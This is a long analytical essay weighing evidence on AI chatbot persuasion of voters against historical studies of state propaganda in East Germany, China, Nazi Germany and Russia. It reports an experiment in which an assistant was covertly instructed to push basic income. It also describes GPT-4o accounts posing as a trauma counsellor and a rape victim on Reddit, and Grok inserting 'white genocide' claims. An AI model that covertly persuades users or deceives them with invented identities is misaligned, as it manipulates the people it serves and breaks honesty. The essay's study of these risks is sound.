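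Velez and colleagues list limitations that could make their estimate too high or too low. The payments and the prompts about money created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would, and the researchers would expect even smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. On the other hand, a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of adding a paragraph to its instructions, or feed it slanted sources. Participants had known the assistant for only four weeks, and they knew they were in a study that might show them persuasive material. The sample was also more Democratic and more likely to vote than the electorate in the three states. The researchers had planned a second follow-up four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small, so the experiment can't show whether that effect lasted.

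### How often people bring up politics

The experiment's assistant could try to persuade people only when a conversation gave it an opening, and some subjects came up far more often than others. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform and economic problems 1.8%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. If direct experience makes people harder to persuade, a would-be persuader gets few openings on the distant subjects where persuasion should be easiest, because people talk most about what they live with.

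Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found a similar pattern in 250,000 conversations on its Claude app from one week in late September. Of every 10,000 American conversations, about 575 touched on politics, public policy or social issues in the broadest sense. About 51 concerned elections or voting, and in one the user asked whom or what to vote for.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic data from April and May 2026, uses a narrower category of political conversation. This category made up about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later.

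These shares understate how many people a chatbot could reach. In the field experiment, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, but this reached 60% of the people because each had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks. At the same rate of use, the 0.51% of conversations about elections would amount to one for every three users. A few people who follow politics closely probably account for many of these conversations, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

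The shares also rise sharply when people have a decision to make. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide on judicial races and ballot measures.

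### The price of starting a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, calculated the cost to a campaign of getting people to talk to its chatbot. In their survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, with and without a $1 payment, and compared the cost with that of unskippable YouTube advertisements.

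| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect, percentage points | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Meta advertisement for a chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect. For the unpaid chat, $3.68 ÷ 0.05 is about $74 per person persuaded. Persuading a person here means gaining one more supporter of the tuition policy, which is easier than changing a vote for president.

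AI is cheaper on these figures, but the result depends almost entirely on how much of a video's survey effect is assumed to carry over to the real world. People watch a video more carefully in a survey than before a YouTube clip, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for the video and did not reduce the chatbot's effect. At the median estimate, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded. Advertising becomes the cheaper method once it keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect. They acknowledge that their comparison may favor the chatbot, because people recruited through Meta engaged less in the conversations than the survey panel did.

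Of 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 of them, and that a month of YouTube advertisements reaching 42 million people would persuade 21,000. Both come to roughly one person persuaded for every 2,000 reached, because the low response rate offsets the chatbot's much larger effect on each person who talks to it.

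Campaigns ran into the same problem in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of them using chatbots to text voters, including that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. But one campaign told CBS that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

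For every 100,000 people texted, that means 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long exchanges. AI removes the shortage of canvassers, but few people want to talk to one. If everyone who replied moved as much as Chen and colleagues' participants did after five weeks, the campaign would win over 85 people, or 0.085% of its list. The average effect of late campaign contact in Kalla and Broockman's review was 0.13 percentage points.

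### Did the midterms show that AI persuasion doesn't work?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments. He thinks getting people's attention is difficult, and changing the views they already hold is harder still. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues, reported after his article came out in September, supported his view on attention.

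Karthik Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world. His main example is the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed minds, he reasons, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

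The election result is weak evidence of how well the advertisements worked. A president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and most Americans had been unhappy with Trump's handling of the cost of living since early in the year. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Polls taken in October would already include the effect of anything that aired in September, so only very late persuasion would show up as a polling error. Polls also go wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as which party's supporters answer the phone. A four-point polling error could easily hide a half-point advertising effect, which would be a normal size for a general election.

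More fundamentally, the laboratory results that worry people come from conversations. AI may make an advertisement cheaper to produce, but the viewer still can't ask it questions. Even if we knew that these AI-generated advertisements had failed completely, we would have learned little about chatbots.

The party that bought nearly all the AI-made advertisements did worse than its polls, which would be hard to explain if, as the most extreme claim has it, they could move voters by ten or twenty points. To detect smaller effects, researchers would need to compare neighbouring areas that saw different numbers of AI-made advertisements, as Sides and colleagues did for ordinary ones, or have campaigns pick at random which voters their chatbots text.

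Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on groups using its models for covert propaganda, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had the model write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that those operations failed to find an audience, but weak evidence about operations OpenAI did not catch, which may have been better. His last argument is that nobody seems to have met a bot that changed their mind, but people persuaded by a hidden source would not know it. In the field experiment, the hidden instruction raised suspicion by only about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale.

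### Whether experiments understate what models can do

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, agrees that AI seems less persuasive in the world than in the laboratory. He defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving people. He places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional, giving more weight to its apparently small effects in the world than to the experiments. But he also thinks the experiments may understate what the models can do, partly because ethical rules keep researchers from letting them lie.

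His best example comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the forum's style, and they ranked the model at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself without telling anyone, and those accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users. The accounts used invented identities to suit the argument, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim.

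The two percentiles measure slightly different things. One is based on how persuasive contractors thought the arguments were, and Chen and colleagues warn that such ratings rarely match actual changes of mind. So some of the jump may come from switching to a better measure. The simplest kinds of lying don't seem to make AI much more persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that claimed to be human was as persuasive as one that admitted to being an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to make up facts didn't make it more persuasive. But an invented life story may work better, because it offers the listener somebody else's experience in place of their own.

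The Zurich accounts reached people easily because users of that forum ask strangers to argue with them. Linch is concerned with how much a model could change the mind of someone who is listening, while Simon and Tadepalli are mostly concerned with how few people listen. All three could be right, because a model twice as persuasive as today's would still get a reply from 1.7% of the people it texted.

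### What could change as people rely more on assistants

The most obvious way for AI persuasion to reach more people is for chatbot use to grow. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Twice as many conversations would give a biased assistant about twice as many chances to persuade. Judging by the field experiment, though, a few more passing remarks would have little effect, and a company that made the remarks longer or more frequent would be easier to catch. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once.

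A company could instead tilt its assistant slightly to the left or right on every subject, which would give it far more chances to persuade users than basic income did. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors would also have more to find, since they could ask the chatbot the same questions before and after a change and compare the answers. That protection depends on someone doing the audits.

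Trust may build up over years, and no experiment has run long enough to measure this. The hidden persuasion moved participants who already trusted the platform by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who did not. The direction of this difference fits Barnes's scenario of a trusted assistant, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The limit on reach seems weakest when people ask a chatbot for help with a decision. Robert Siebelink, a 54-year-old Californian quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), faced 61 candidates for governor and many more in lesser races. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. A voter like him is already attentive, expects an answer of more than 54 words, and wants a recommendation, so advice doesn't seem intrusive. In a race between two judges he doesn't know, he may also have no party label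 to go by and no experience of his own to check the answer against.

Others besides the company that runs the chatbot could exploit this. Campaign strategists have begun publishing material in formats that chatbots tend to draw on, such as bullet points, hoping for more favorable answers about their candidates. Velez and colleagues think that slanting an assistant's sources could have larger effects than they found. Their experiment didn't test this; their assistant inserted an opinion into conversations about other topics. When people ask a chatbot which judge to vote for, they start the kind of conversation that Chen and colleagues had to pay for.

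## State propaganda that contradicted daily life

Campaigns and chatbots struggle to get people's attention, but a government that runs the television stations, newspapers and schools can reach almost everyone, year after year. Such states come closest to a test of unlimited exposure, although even a broadcasting monopoly can't make people watch. If people still don't believe the government's messages, something other than reach must be limiting persuasion.

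A failure of state propaganda counts as evidence of the experience check only if the propaganda made a claim that people could test in their own lives. People must also have had few other sources of information, because those sources may have changed their minds instead, as newspapers may have done with Argentina's inflation figures. Finally, someone must have found out what people really believed, which is difficult where people can lose their jobs for giving the wrong answer.

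### Life with and without West German television

In autumn 1989, East Germans marched against their communist government. State media first ignored the protests, then blamed them on a few "antisocial thugs", while West German television reported them to anyone who could pick up its signal, according to research by the political scientist Holger Lutz Kern quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). Terrain and distance kept the signal out of some areas, notably most of the Dresden district in the south-east.

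Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula used this patchy reception to study what happens when people catch their government censoring the news. According to their summary for the American Journal of Political Science, they matched 17,551 approval ratings of the state media from weekly surveys with the daily content of West German news programmes. Viewers who could see what the state news was leaving out strongly disapproved of it. Gläßel and Paula think the risk of such a backlash is why many autocrats now censor selectively. Rozenas gave a similar reason why Russian television did not hide bad economic news.

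East Germans faced shortages whether or not they received a Western signal, so shortages can't explain why the ratings differed. People near the marches could see that the crowd was more than a few thugs, but most of the country could only hear about it. The comparison therefore shows the effect of alternative information. However, the ratings measure approval of news programmes, and people can dislike a programme while believing much of its reporting.

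However, access to West German television seems to have made East Germans in one survey more supportive of communist rule. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, analysed the answers of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, whom a state research institute questioned between November 1988 and February 1989.

A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers found almost no difference, but people who disliked the regime may have been more likely to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared the Dresden district, where about 32% of respondents watched West German television at least occasionally, with districts where about 98% did. If reception is the only relevant difference between the districts, the gap in average support must come from the extra 66% who watched. On a four-point scale of agreement with Marxism-Leninism, a gap of about 0.1 implies an effect of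 about 0.15 on those people. Adjusted for age, sex and parents' occupations, the effects on three measures of support ranged from 0.19 to 0.26. A 1984 survey gave similar results, as did replacing Dresden with Greifswald, another town with poor reception.

Kern and Hainmueller's explanation is that East Germans watched West German television mostly for entertainment, which made a dull life more bearable. Access to it raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The broadcasts may also have put some viewers off capitalism by showing unemployment and crime, but the evidence for that is weaker.

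Applications to emigrate followed the same pattern. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception averaged 6.0 applications a year per 1,000 residents between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. There were only 16 counties, but applicants risked losing their jobs, so this is a costlier sign of discontent than a survey answer. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, local officials reported that every applicant had withdrawn. (They were pleading to keep the dish, so they had reason to exaggerate.)

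People around Dresden had the same state media as other East Germans but much less alternative information. Yet they were somewhat less loyal to the regime, when they should have been the most loyal if propaganda prevailed wherever alternative information was missing. We would expect this if people judged communism partly by how they lived under it. But the lack of anything good to watch was also part of their daily life, and they complained to the authorities about it. Their discontent shows that experience affected support for the regime, but not that people used their experience to test particular claims.

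The two findings are compatible because they concern different moments and answer different questions. Years of films and quiz shows could make the regime more tolerable, and reports of a crisis could later make the regime's news programmes look dishonest. That disapproval need not have led people to protest. The Monkey Cage describes work in which Kern argues that West German television did not help spur the revolution.

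### China's reversal of Zero-COVID

For almost three years, China locked down whole cities under its Zero-COVID policy, and state media praised the policy as better than any other country's response. Protests spread in November 2022. In early December the government dropped nearly all the restrictions, and state media began to play down the virus.

*Twisted tongue* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) reports a survey experiment run that month with 3,314 people in China. Some read a real report from the state news agency Xinhua in favour of reopening. Others first read a November report in favour of Zero-COVID, then the reopening report. The reports were either "soft", citing experts and evidence, or "hard", using slogans and commands. A control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky.

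| Reports shown | Rating of the government's COVID record | Preference for reopening | Willingness to protest against a local lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, reopening only | No clear change | +0.25 | No clear change |
| Hard, reopening only | No clear change | +0.17 | No clear change |
| Soft, Zero-COVID then reopening | −0.16 | Less certain rise | No clear change |
| Hard, Zero-COVID then reopening | No clear change | Less certain rise | −0.23 |

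The figures are points on seven-point scales. None of the reports improved the government's rating, though the control group's average of 5.13 left room for a rise. The contradictory soft reports lowered the rating slightly. People did express more support for reopening, but Yang and Zhu suggest that the reports may have changed few minds about it and instead made people more comfortable admitting that they already wanted it.

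The propaganda may have failed because it contradicted what people had lived through, but this evidence doesn't establish that. People could believe the reports supporting reopening without denying that they had been locked in. The government's rating clearly fell only when experts in one report contradicted experts in another, which a reader could notice without ever having been in quarantine. Whether three years of restrictions were a success is also partly a credence claim, because nobody could see how many people would have died without them. Comparing residents of cities that had long lockdowns with residents of cities that largely escaped them would come closer to testing the effect of direct experience.

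Real events can also help propaganda. Dan Chen's *Political context and citizen information* (2019), which reports an earlier online experiment in China, found that propaganda did not persuade average internet users. But it did improve politically informed people's opinions of how the government was handling several issues, including corruption and the economy, where real changes supported the message. Zaller's model allows for this, since attentive people resist only messages that conflict with their leanings, and these messages agreed with things they knew.

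Informed people learn about an anticorruption campaign mostly from the news, though, and the Chinese state controls much of the news. If people had been checking propaganda against direct experience, informed people should have had no advantage in judging claims about the economy, since everyone lives in it. Chen's result is better evidence that propaganda works when it fits what people have already learned, from whatever source.

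### A distant defeat and a nearby road

In November 1942 Hitler told Germans that Stalingrad was practically in their hands. The last German troops there surrendered in February 1943. *The "Hitler Myth"* (1987), by the historian Ian Kershaw, traces the public's reaction through the regime's secret reports on morale. After the defeat, those reports recorded distrust of official news and criticism of Hitler himself, whereas people had previously tended to blame his subordinates.

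Hardly anyone in Germany had seen the battle. Many families had lost a son or a husband, so they had direct experience of the war's deaths but not of who was winning. People could learn more about that from soldiers' letters and illegal foreign broadcasts, but they didn't need either, because German radio itself announced the loss of the army. As in China in 2022, people could compare the state's latest statements with those from a few months earlier and see that it had misled them.

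The morale reports are a poor substitute for a survey. Germans were careful about what they said near informers, and officials could slant a report to suit their superiors. There was also no comparison group of people who had not been exposed to the propaganda or had not experienced the defeat.

A decade earlier, the regime had gained support from something people could see. In *Highway to Hitler*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) studied the building of Germany's motorways, which began in earnest between the election of November 1933 and the referendum of August 1934 on making Hitler both chancellor and president. Across more than 3,000 towns and cities, those closer to construction shifted towards Hitler relative to those further away. They estimate that 8% to 17% of the voters who had opposed the Nazis switched because of the roads. Planners could have favoured friendly districts, so they also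 calculated where the cheapest routes between major cities would run, given the hills and rivers. Towns near those routes showed the same shift.

Propaganda presented the roads as the cure for unemployment, but they employed only 59,000 people by August 1934, and unemployment fell about as fast in towns far from construction as in towns near it. Still, unemployment halved nationwide between 1933 and 1934, so the message matched what many people saw around them, even though it was wrong about the cause.

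Distance from construction made no clear difference to the vote where radio reception was below the median, but the relationship was about four times as strong where reception was above it. People near a building site could see that the government was building roads, and the broadcasts apparently persuaded them that this meant Germany was recovering. Their real experience made the larger claim easier to believe. Barnes's trusted assistant would gain influence over its users in much the same way.

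News that the road was coming seems to have been enough, even without visible construction. Stretches that the government had approved but not yet begun had about as much effect as those already under way, though residents there had little to see besides engineers marking out the route.

These were also votes in a dictatorship, and some people may have seen a huge project nearby as a sign that opposition was hopeless. Voigtländer and Voth think this less likely, given how popular the regime later became, and they found no link between construction and signs of electoral fraud. They add that their argument holds either way, because the referendum's purpose was to display support. But if people voted for the regime because opposition seemed hopeless, their votes don't show that their beliefs changed.

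### Where propaganda changed beliefs

Maja Adena and colleagues found in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) that, after Hitler took power, Nazi radio propaganda worked best in places with a history of antisemitism and backfired in places without one.

Schools had a longer-lasting effect. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used German surveys from 1996 and 2006, which included questions such as whether Jews exploit their status as victims for money (described in their *Taught to hate*). Germans born in the 1920s and 1930s had much more negative views of Jews than others. The difference was largest among those born in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schooling was probably more effective than radio or cinema.

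Fear of the Nazi state can't explain answers that people gave half a century after it fell. Open antisemitism was socially embarrassing by then, so respondents who misreported their prejudice probably understated it. Pupils also had little daily experience that could contradict the lessons. Jews made up about half a percent of the population, and the regime drove out or murdered most of them, so many pupils would hardly have known any Jewish people. Growing up in a free country afterwards, with access to alternative information, did not undo the effect of the lessons.

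China's more recent school reform allows a cleaner comparison because provinces adopted it in different years. Between 2004 and 2010, they introduced a new high school politics curriculum that the government had designed to shape pupils' views. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. Suppose one province switched textbooks in 2007 and another in 2008. Pupils who entered high school in 2006 used the old books in both provinces, but those who entered in 2007 used the new ones only in the first. If the views of the two year groups differ more in the first province than in the second, the textbooks are the likely reason.

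Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and less effective, and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and invested less in stocks and bonds. Their views on ethnic identity did not clearly change. The curriculum also promoted environmental protection, but if anything these students supported it less, perhaps because they saw it as a threat to economic growth. Direct experience is unlikely to explain this result, because the students lived in Beijing, where smog would have reinforced the lesson.

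Bribery is the most interesting item because the curriculum changed students' beliefs about it even though people in China can encounter it at a hospital or a government office. Teenagers may have had few dealings with officials, so they may have read the textbooks before they had much experience to compare them with. A follow-up at age 40, after the same people had registered businesses or sought hospital care for their parents, would show whether the change in beliefs lasted. The students also knew that politics influenced the curriculum and could read other views online, but they were an elite group and may not represent Chinese pupils in general.

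Russian television reached Ukrainians who had plenty of other channels. Its analogue signal crossed the border unevenly, so one village could receive it while its neighbour could not. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared places with and without reception in Ukraine's two elections of 2014, soon after Russia annexed Crimea. Access to the signal raised the vote for politicians opposed to the new government in Kyiv. The broadcasts persuaded people in areas that had previously supported pro-Russian candidates, but people who already disliked Russia were unaffected or moved the other way. Surveys showed that attitudes had changed too, so the effect was not only higher turnout among existing supporters.

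Neighbouring villages had much the same experiences that year, so experience can't explain the difference between villages with the signal and those without it. There is also no sign that experience affected who within a village was persuaded. Past loyalty predicted who was persuaded, and loyalty falls under the acceptance limit.

In *Propaganda That Sells*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, Anton Shirikov argues that such loyalty matters so much to state media because most Russians already support Vladimir Putin, and the media can keep their trust by telling them what they believe and like to hear. He tested this in an online experiment with over 22,000 Russians, who took a quiz on spotting fake news in which he randomly changed the outlet a story seemed to come from. Putin's supporters were more likely to believe a story under a state outlet's logo than under an independent one's, even when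 it was false. That advantage disappeared when a state outlet appeared to have published a story critical of the government.

Most people in Shirikov's surveys agreed that the state outlets lacked independence, but most still thought them accurate. In the weighted-average model, knowing about a source's bias should lower its influence, but it doesn't if people think the bias points towards the truth. Shirikov argues that the media can draw on this trust when they have bad news to explain, and Russian television does so partly by shifting the blame for economic trouble.

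### Whether alternative information did the work

Judged by what people could see, what else they could hear and what researchers measured, the cases look like this:

| Case | What people could see for themselves | Other sources | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1989 | Shortages and, for some, the protests | West German television in most areas | Ratings of state news |
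| China, 2022 | Lockdowns and their sudden end | Acquaintances and a censored internet | Survey answers |
| Germany after Stalingrad | Bereavement | Soldiers' letters, illegal foreign radio | Officials' reports on morale |
| German motorways, 1934 | Construction sites, falling unemployment | Few legal ones | Votes under intimidation |
| Nazi schooling | Very little | Free media after 1945 | Survey answers in a democracy |
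| China's curriculum | A few dealings with officials | Family and the internet | Survey answers, reported behaviour |
| Russian television in Ukraine | Fighting, for those near it | Ukrainian television | Votes and survey answers |

None of these cases combines a claim that daily life contradicted, an audience without other sources, and a reliable measure of belief. The best measures come from Nazi schooling and Ukraine, where people couldn't check most of the claims against their own experience. In the cases where people could check, they usually had other sources as well.

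Independent news can change how people vote even when their direct experience is the same. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, about three-quarters of the population could receive the only national television channel independent of the government. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, found that access to the channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. Russians with and without the channel had the same government and had lived through the same decade. If that experience had been enough for them to judge the government, the channel would have made little difference.

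A more recent experiment was designed to separate the effect of thinking harder about propaganda from the effect of hearing an alternative. *Still Watching, Less Persuaded* reports that 1,176 Russians spent four weeks analysing television reports. Some analysed only state channels, others both state and non-governmental ones. Two weeks later, support for the regime had fallen in both groups, but trust in state media had not.

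So people can become less supportive after studying nothing but propaganda. The researchers attribute this partly to people paying closer attention to familiar content, and partly to people getting more news from non-government sources afterwards. Both mechanisms worked mainly among people who were already sceptical. Some of that scepticism may have come from their own lives, but the researchers didn't trace its source.

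Experience and alternative information may also depend on each other. An East German who had spent the morning looking for spare parts had a reason to believe a Western report on the failing economy over a domestic one on record production. Her experience helped her choose between the two reports, even though she couldn't check the national figures herself. In that case, only part of the effect came from the broadcast. To measure how much experience contributed, a researcher would need to compare people who received the same broadcast but had seen different amounts of shortage, which none of these studies did.

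### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Some propaganda seems too implausible to have been designed to persuade. In Syria under Hafez al-Assad, official rhetoric called the president the country's premier pharmacist. Lisa Wedeen, a political scientist who did fieldwork there, argued in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) that the regime needed people only to act as if they believed such claims, and that each public repetition showed everyone who was in charge.

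Haifeng Huang argues that propaganda can signal a government's strength even when viewers don't believe it. Any government can broadcast something sensible, but it takes money, organisation and control over the media to fill the national news with dull self-praise at seven every evening, unopposed. Viewers who laugh at the programme still learn that the government can do this, and conclude that protesting would be dangerous. In a simple persuasion study, the programme would look like a complete failure because it persuaded no one that its content was true.

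In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang (2018) tested the theory on 598 Chinese internet users in 2016. Each read either nothing or one of three real pieces of propaganda: a gushing poem to the Communist Party leader Xi Jinping, a furious editorial against a businessman who had criticised him, or a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with that year's televised New Year gala, which Chinese viewers had widely mocked.

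Across the three groups, propaganda lowered people's opinions of the country and its government by the equivalent of about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and their willingness to join a "collective walk", a familiar code word for a protest, by about 7. The poem lowered opinions the most. The gala report, which came closest to contradicting something the audience had seen for itself, had no detectable effect on opinions. This may be because its language was blander, as Huang suggests, or because people at home could not know what viewers overseas thought.

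The people who read propaganda also gave more critical answers about the government, which they would presumably have hidden if they were just as willing to protest as others but more afraid to admit it. The sample was small, and several of the differences were barely statistically significant. But Yang and Zhu found something similar six years later, when the contradictory hard reports reduced willingness to protest without improving opinions of the government. They think a regime may look stronger when it reverses its official line without embarrassment. The hard report for reopening did not reduce willingness to protest on its own, because it made people more likely to think a protest against a local lockdown was justified.

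A state that tells hungry people they are well fed may be demonstrating that they can't contradict it. If so, their disbelief is weaker evidence of a ceiling on persuasion, because we can learn little from it about how they would respond to a government that tried to convince them with better arguments and a more plausible story. Huang adds that intimidation keeps people from protesting but makes them like the government less, which becomes dangerous for the government once its power weakens.

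### What people admit to believing

The economist Timur Kuran, whose main account of the subject is *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly professing a view one does not hold, usually from fear or social pressure. Its effect on the evidence depends on the direction of the pressure. In a dictatorship, it mostly makes propaganda look more successful than it is, because doubters pretend to agree.

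Pressure to answer favorably makes some of the failures more convincing, because Chinese respondents who rated their government lower after reading its own reports did so despite that pressure. It also makes several successes less convincing, including the motorway vote and the shift in stated preference for reopening. Cantoni and colleagues worded their questions so that they wouldn't look like an exam, and they report that respondents didn't seem to be reciting correct answers, but they couldn't entirely rule out that some were being cautious.

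Yang and Zhu defend their survey by arguing that the chaos of late 2022 briefly made it safer to speak. They also argue that the lies people tell in public matter in themselves, because a government that can make people lie can stay in power. That second argument is a good one for studying regime stability, but it doesn't help establish whether experience limits belief.

The East German survey shows how hard it is to tell whether people believed what they professed. Its organisers handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn. Even so, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell, 78% of respondents largely or fully agreed that they felt closely attached to East Germany, and 64% that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview. Either many of them meant it, or they didn't trust that their answers were anonymous. Kern and Hainmueller point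 out that lying would distort their comparison only if it was more common on one side of the reception boundary than on the other.

Kuran used preference falsification to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Suppose 100 people privately oppose a government. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is out, another once two are, and so on up to 99. When the first goes out, all the others follow in turn. Now change a single person, so that the one who needed one companion needs two. The first protester goes out and nobody follows. Private opinion is identical in both countries, but one government falls and the other looks secure. (What people believe about their fellow citizens matters here too, and propaganda can influence that.)

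A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence of when or why people stopped believing. Some East Germans may have disbelieved the propaganda for decades because of what they saw in the shops. Others may have believed it until the government lost control, and then remembered always doubting it.

Historians' choice of cases also makes direct experience look like a stronger check on propaganda than it is, even when their account of each case is accurate. They return to East Germany in 1989 because the regime fell, and to Stalingrad because Germany lost the war. Governments whose propaganda contradicted daily life for years without dramatic consequences get less attention, as do the citizens who kept believing it.

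In the first half of 1934, Social Democratic agents in Nazi Germany reported that people were apathetic, complained constantly and told endless jokes about their leaders, and Nazi meetings were badly attended, according to histories that Voigtländer and Voth cite. The defence minister threatened a coup. If the army had removed Hitler that summer, Nazi Germany would probably now be a standard example of propaganda failing because it contradicted reality. Instead, Hitler had his rivals murdered, and by the late 1930s his regime was one of the most popular in German history.

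## How messages change the meaning and memory of an experience

Germans living near the new motorways in 1934 were right about what they saw, but propaganda influenced what they took it to mean. A persuader can accept what people experienced and still suggest how to interpret it or who was responsible for it, and may be able to change how they later remember it.

### When experience is ambiguous

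A new sweater may feel soft in the shop because the wool is good or because it has a finish that will wash out, and the buyer can't tell which by touch. In *Consumer Learning* (1986), Stephen Hoch and Young-Won Ha studied how advertising affects people who have ambiguous evidence like this. They expected people to treat an advertisement's claim as a hypothesis and test it by examining the product.

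According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Hoch & Ha (1986)*, Hoch and Ha used real products and counted the evidence as ambiguous when judges disagreed about quality. Advertising had little or no effect on people's ratings when the evidence was clear, but a dramatic effect when it was ambiguous. People spent a disproportionate share of their time examining the advertised brand and found support for the claim in what they saw. Advertisements shown before the inspection had more influence than those shown afterwards, which suggests that the advertisements mainly changed what people noticed. In *Ambiguity, Processing Strategy, and Advertising-Evidence Interactions*, Ha and Hoch (1989) again found that ambiguity was important, and that how people processed the information also mattered.

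This is a problem for the weighted-average model, in which the shopper's own estimate of price rises stays at 10% while messages pull against it. Suppose the government's claim of a 2% rise makes her notice the items that have stayed cheap, so that the same shopping trips now suggest a rise of 7%. Her experience still gets four-fifths of the weight and the endlessly repeated message gets one-fifth, so her belief settles at

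0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6%

Her belief would have settled at 8.4% if the message had not affected how she interpreted her shopping. The new interpretation lowers it by another 2.4 points, more than the 1.6 points from the message's direct effect as evidence. She would also feel, with some justification, that she was relying mostly on her own experience.

People rarely notice this. *Product Experience Is Seductive* (Hoch, 2002) argues that they are on guard against advertisements, because they know someone wants to sell them something, but not against experience, which nobody seems to have staged. Experience also has no comparison group, so someone who takes a cold remedy and recovers doesn't see how quickly she would have recovered without it. Hoch cites research in which people who had seen an advertisement before trying a product considered the trial more informative. In the model's terms,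 the advertisement would have made their experience seem more precise as well as influencing what they learned from it.

Much of this research concerns everyday goods of fairly similar quality, where a mistake does little harm. Clear experience also still has a strong effect. Kopalle and Lehmann's *The Effects of Advertised and Observed Quality* reports two computer-controlled shopping experiments in which observed quality changed people's expectations more than advertised quality did. Participants also discounted good news and accepted bad news more readily, as Argentines did with inflation figures, which is a problem for a government trying to convince people that their lives are improving.

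In *From Fog to Smog*, Barwick, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when China began publishing real-time air pollution readings. City residents were already breathing the air and could see the haze. But in a summary of their research, Barwick and colleagues explain that few people knew about PM2.5, the fine particles that were the main pollutant in many cities, and that government agencies and the media often called the haze fog.

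The programme reached different cities at different times, mostly in 2013 and 2014, so the researchers could compare cities that had readings with cities still waiting for them. Once they had readings, people searched online for pollution-related topics more often, did more to avoid polluted air outdoors, and spent more on protective products. These responses reduced deaths from pollution. By a conservative estimate, the health benefits were about ten times the programme's cost.

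Years of breathing the air had not produced this response. The readings changed how people interpreted what they could already see, but they also gave people information that their senses could not, such as which of two grey days was more dangerous. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing hazy days, when the readings partly relabelled something visible, with polluted days that looked clear. It is also hard to know how many people had been misled by the talk of fog. Someone could have known that the haze was dirty without knowing that it could kill.

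### Who gets the blame

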